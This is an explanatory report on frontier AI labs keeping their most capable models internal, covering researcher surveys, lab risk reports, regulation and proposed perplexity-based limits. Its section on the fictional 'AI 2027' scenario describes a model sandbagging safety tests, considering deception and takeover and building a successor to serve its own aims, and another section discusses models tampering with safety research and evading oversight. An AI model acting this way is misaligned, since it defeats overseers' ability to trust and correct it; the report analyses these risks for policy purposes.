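Even the speed-up was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included.

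### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would sell models that could do AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits.

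Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies would sell weaker versions. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve such models for themselves or governments. That figure may include some who gave mixed answers.

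| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Selling the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Computing power is scarce and worth more in research | 10 |
| Internal use | Others could copy or misuse the abilities | 6 |
| Public release | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Public release | Governments would intervene against secrecy | 7 |
| Public release | The company's culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
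| Public release | Customers can find uses the company can't | 4 |
| Public release | The secret would get out anyway | 3 |

A former employee of a leading laboratory argued that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. If so, a company should sell that computing only to a customer who would pay more than $1 million for it. A startup founder replied that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which they do by showing investors growing revenue. They also need money to pay their bills, and faster research would not cover the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI.

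The sample is small and the researchers did not choose it at random. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude, an Anthropic product, to sort people's positions, so the reasons are more useful than the proportions. Events so far are closest to the mixed answer, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell strong models with some abilities blocked while using stronger ones themselves. Part of the gap between internal and released models also has ordinary causes. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and a model that staff use today may go on sale in a few months.

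### What a model can reach inside a laboratory

An agent inside the laboratory may be able to change the systems that train and test its successors, as in Apollo Research's scenario, whereas a customer's agent might damage the customer's files. It may also run on the same network as the model weights. Anthropic describes the danger as a model using its access to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Many later decisions depend on those results, so a small change could do harm long after the model made it.

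Such a change could also be hard to find. Programmers notice when a program crashes, but a slightly wrong conclusion in a safety study looks like any other. As the models produce more code and research, people can read a smaller share of it.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent hacking incidents. It was also less confident in its judgement of Model 2's abilities than it had been in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report also covers a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions.

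METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) broadly agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the point of real danger. If the company doesn't notice that it has crossed the threshold, though, it loses the time the warning was supposed to provide.

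Business Standard reported that on 25 November Amodei, replying to critics, listed AI that helps build stronger versions of itself among the areas where AI's autonomy may need limits. Anthropic uses its models for this kind of work. METR found that people still controlled the work and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

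### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that must decide whether to keep using an unreleased model it suspects is dangerous. The model, Agent-4, does most of the company's AI research. Safety staff find suspicious but inconclusive evidence about it. Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its internal calculations, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover.

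An employee leaks the concerns to the press, and the government sets up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The safety staff want to stop using Agent-4 until they have studied it further. Their opponents reply that the evidence is speculative and that a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

The scenario "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain gives it quick extra training, which makes the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own aims. AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down. Staff restrict how copies of the model communicate, catch it lying, shut it down, and build more transparent models.

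AI 2027 resembles the real events of 2026 in some ways, including the divided staff, the leak and the argument about a close rival. But no public evidence shows a real model deliberately sabotaging safety research, and no joint committee of officials and executives has voted on whether to keep a model in use. OpenAI's decision to seal its research model was also easier than the fictional decision about Agent-4, because the harm was plain and OpenAI could do without the model. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research depends on Agent-4.

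OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the first ending, since the company intended to reward better behaviour in later versions built from the same base model. OpenAI said it would look for the cause first, which the fictional company did not do. If extra training removes the symptoms before researchers understand the cause, they lose the evidence they need to find it.

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's twofold speed-up puts real progress several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This supports the scenario's forecast about speed, but it is not evidence about whether a real model would have Agent-4's aims.

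### What the law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before making it available to others, but not if only their own staff use it.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't compare them with the companies' other statements.

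Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts as such an incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company is usually the only party with the evidence, so in practice it decides whether hidden reasoning in an internal model meets that definition. The penalties are small, as calculated earlier, but the law protects some employees who report dangers.

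The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. According to its introductory text, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Regulators could argue that a model is essential to a product if it generates the training data for the version on sale. A company could answer that this is research, which the Act largely exempts before a model reaches the market. While the question remains open, a laboratory has a fair case that the Act does not cover its most capable model.

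Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from access that companies agreed to give. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It is a good sign that four competitors took part at once, but any of them could decline next time.

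After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. The day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to agree within a year on a framework that included independent oversight of advanced models. Such a framework would do little about unreleased models unless it applied from the time a company first runs a model.

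### The employees' letter

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly wanted governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint, because they did not think one company could safely slow down alone.

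The letter's signatories ask for tools to slow down, which commits nobody to using them. They also went on working at companies that were building stronger models. But if nobody can verify that a rival has slowed, each company has a reason not to go first, so the tools do have to come before an agreement. The number of signatories also matters, since it is well over the 770 people OpenAI employed when its staff forced Altman's return in 2023, although they are spread over several companies and have not threatened to resign.

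Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that laboratories use, rejects the case for a slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, he called the fears a distraction and said existing law would impose "incredible" civil and criminal liability on companies whose models did damage. If models proved unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". But a company cannot pay damages far greater than its worth, and Nvidia would lose sales if laboratories trained fewer models.

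### Pachocki's limits

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to decide when companies should stop. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning. He also wants them to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them, so a company could not avoid these rules by keeping a model to itself.

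Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token in a text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually follow. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code. The probabilities below are calculated from the scores, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

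| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown; he expects further large advances |

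Pachocki concedes that laboratories use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that the measure does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it, small improvements would mean larger gains in ability.

A more serious weakness is that the measure misses gains from later training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from reinforcement learning and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed that progress. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which contributed to the cheating behind the July attack. Pachocki proposes using other measurements too, but he has not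 specified them.

Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. That objection matters less for a speed limit than for a test of quality, because a speed limit only has to track roughly how capable models are becoming. The proposal's bigger weakness is that Pachocki has named no first limit and no date. He could have proposed stopping at 0.70, for example, until better monitoring exists. Without a number, companies can support the idea and not have to give anything up.

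Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had anticipated this difficulty. They were divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response, and one warned that the more concrete a line is, the less it matches the danger it stands for. Almost all of them favoured making companies disclose more. OpenAI's publication of its scores is useful as disclosure even if nobody ever agrees on a limit.

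Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, followed OpenAI's example and reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's own base model, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same test data, with OpenAI's permission, and breaks text into the same tokens. Suleyman suggested that comparisons with other laboratories would need a different unit and shared data.

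Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic and developers that publish their weights would accept a cap. Anthropic had not published figures equivalent to OpenAI's. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so before 14 December, when the restrictions that follow its share sale end, and that investors could sue over why the numbers were not in the prospectus. That would explain a short delay in publishing them. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".
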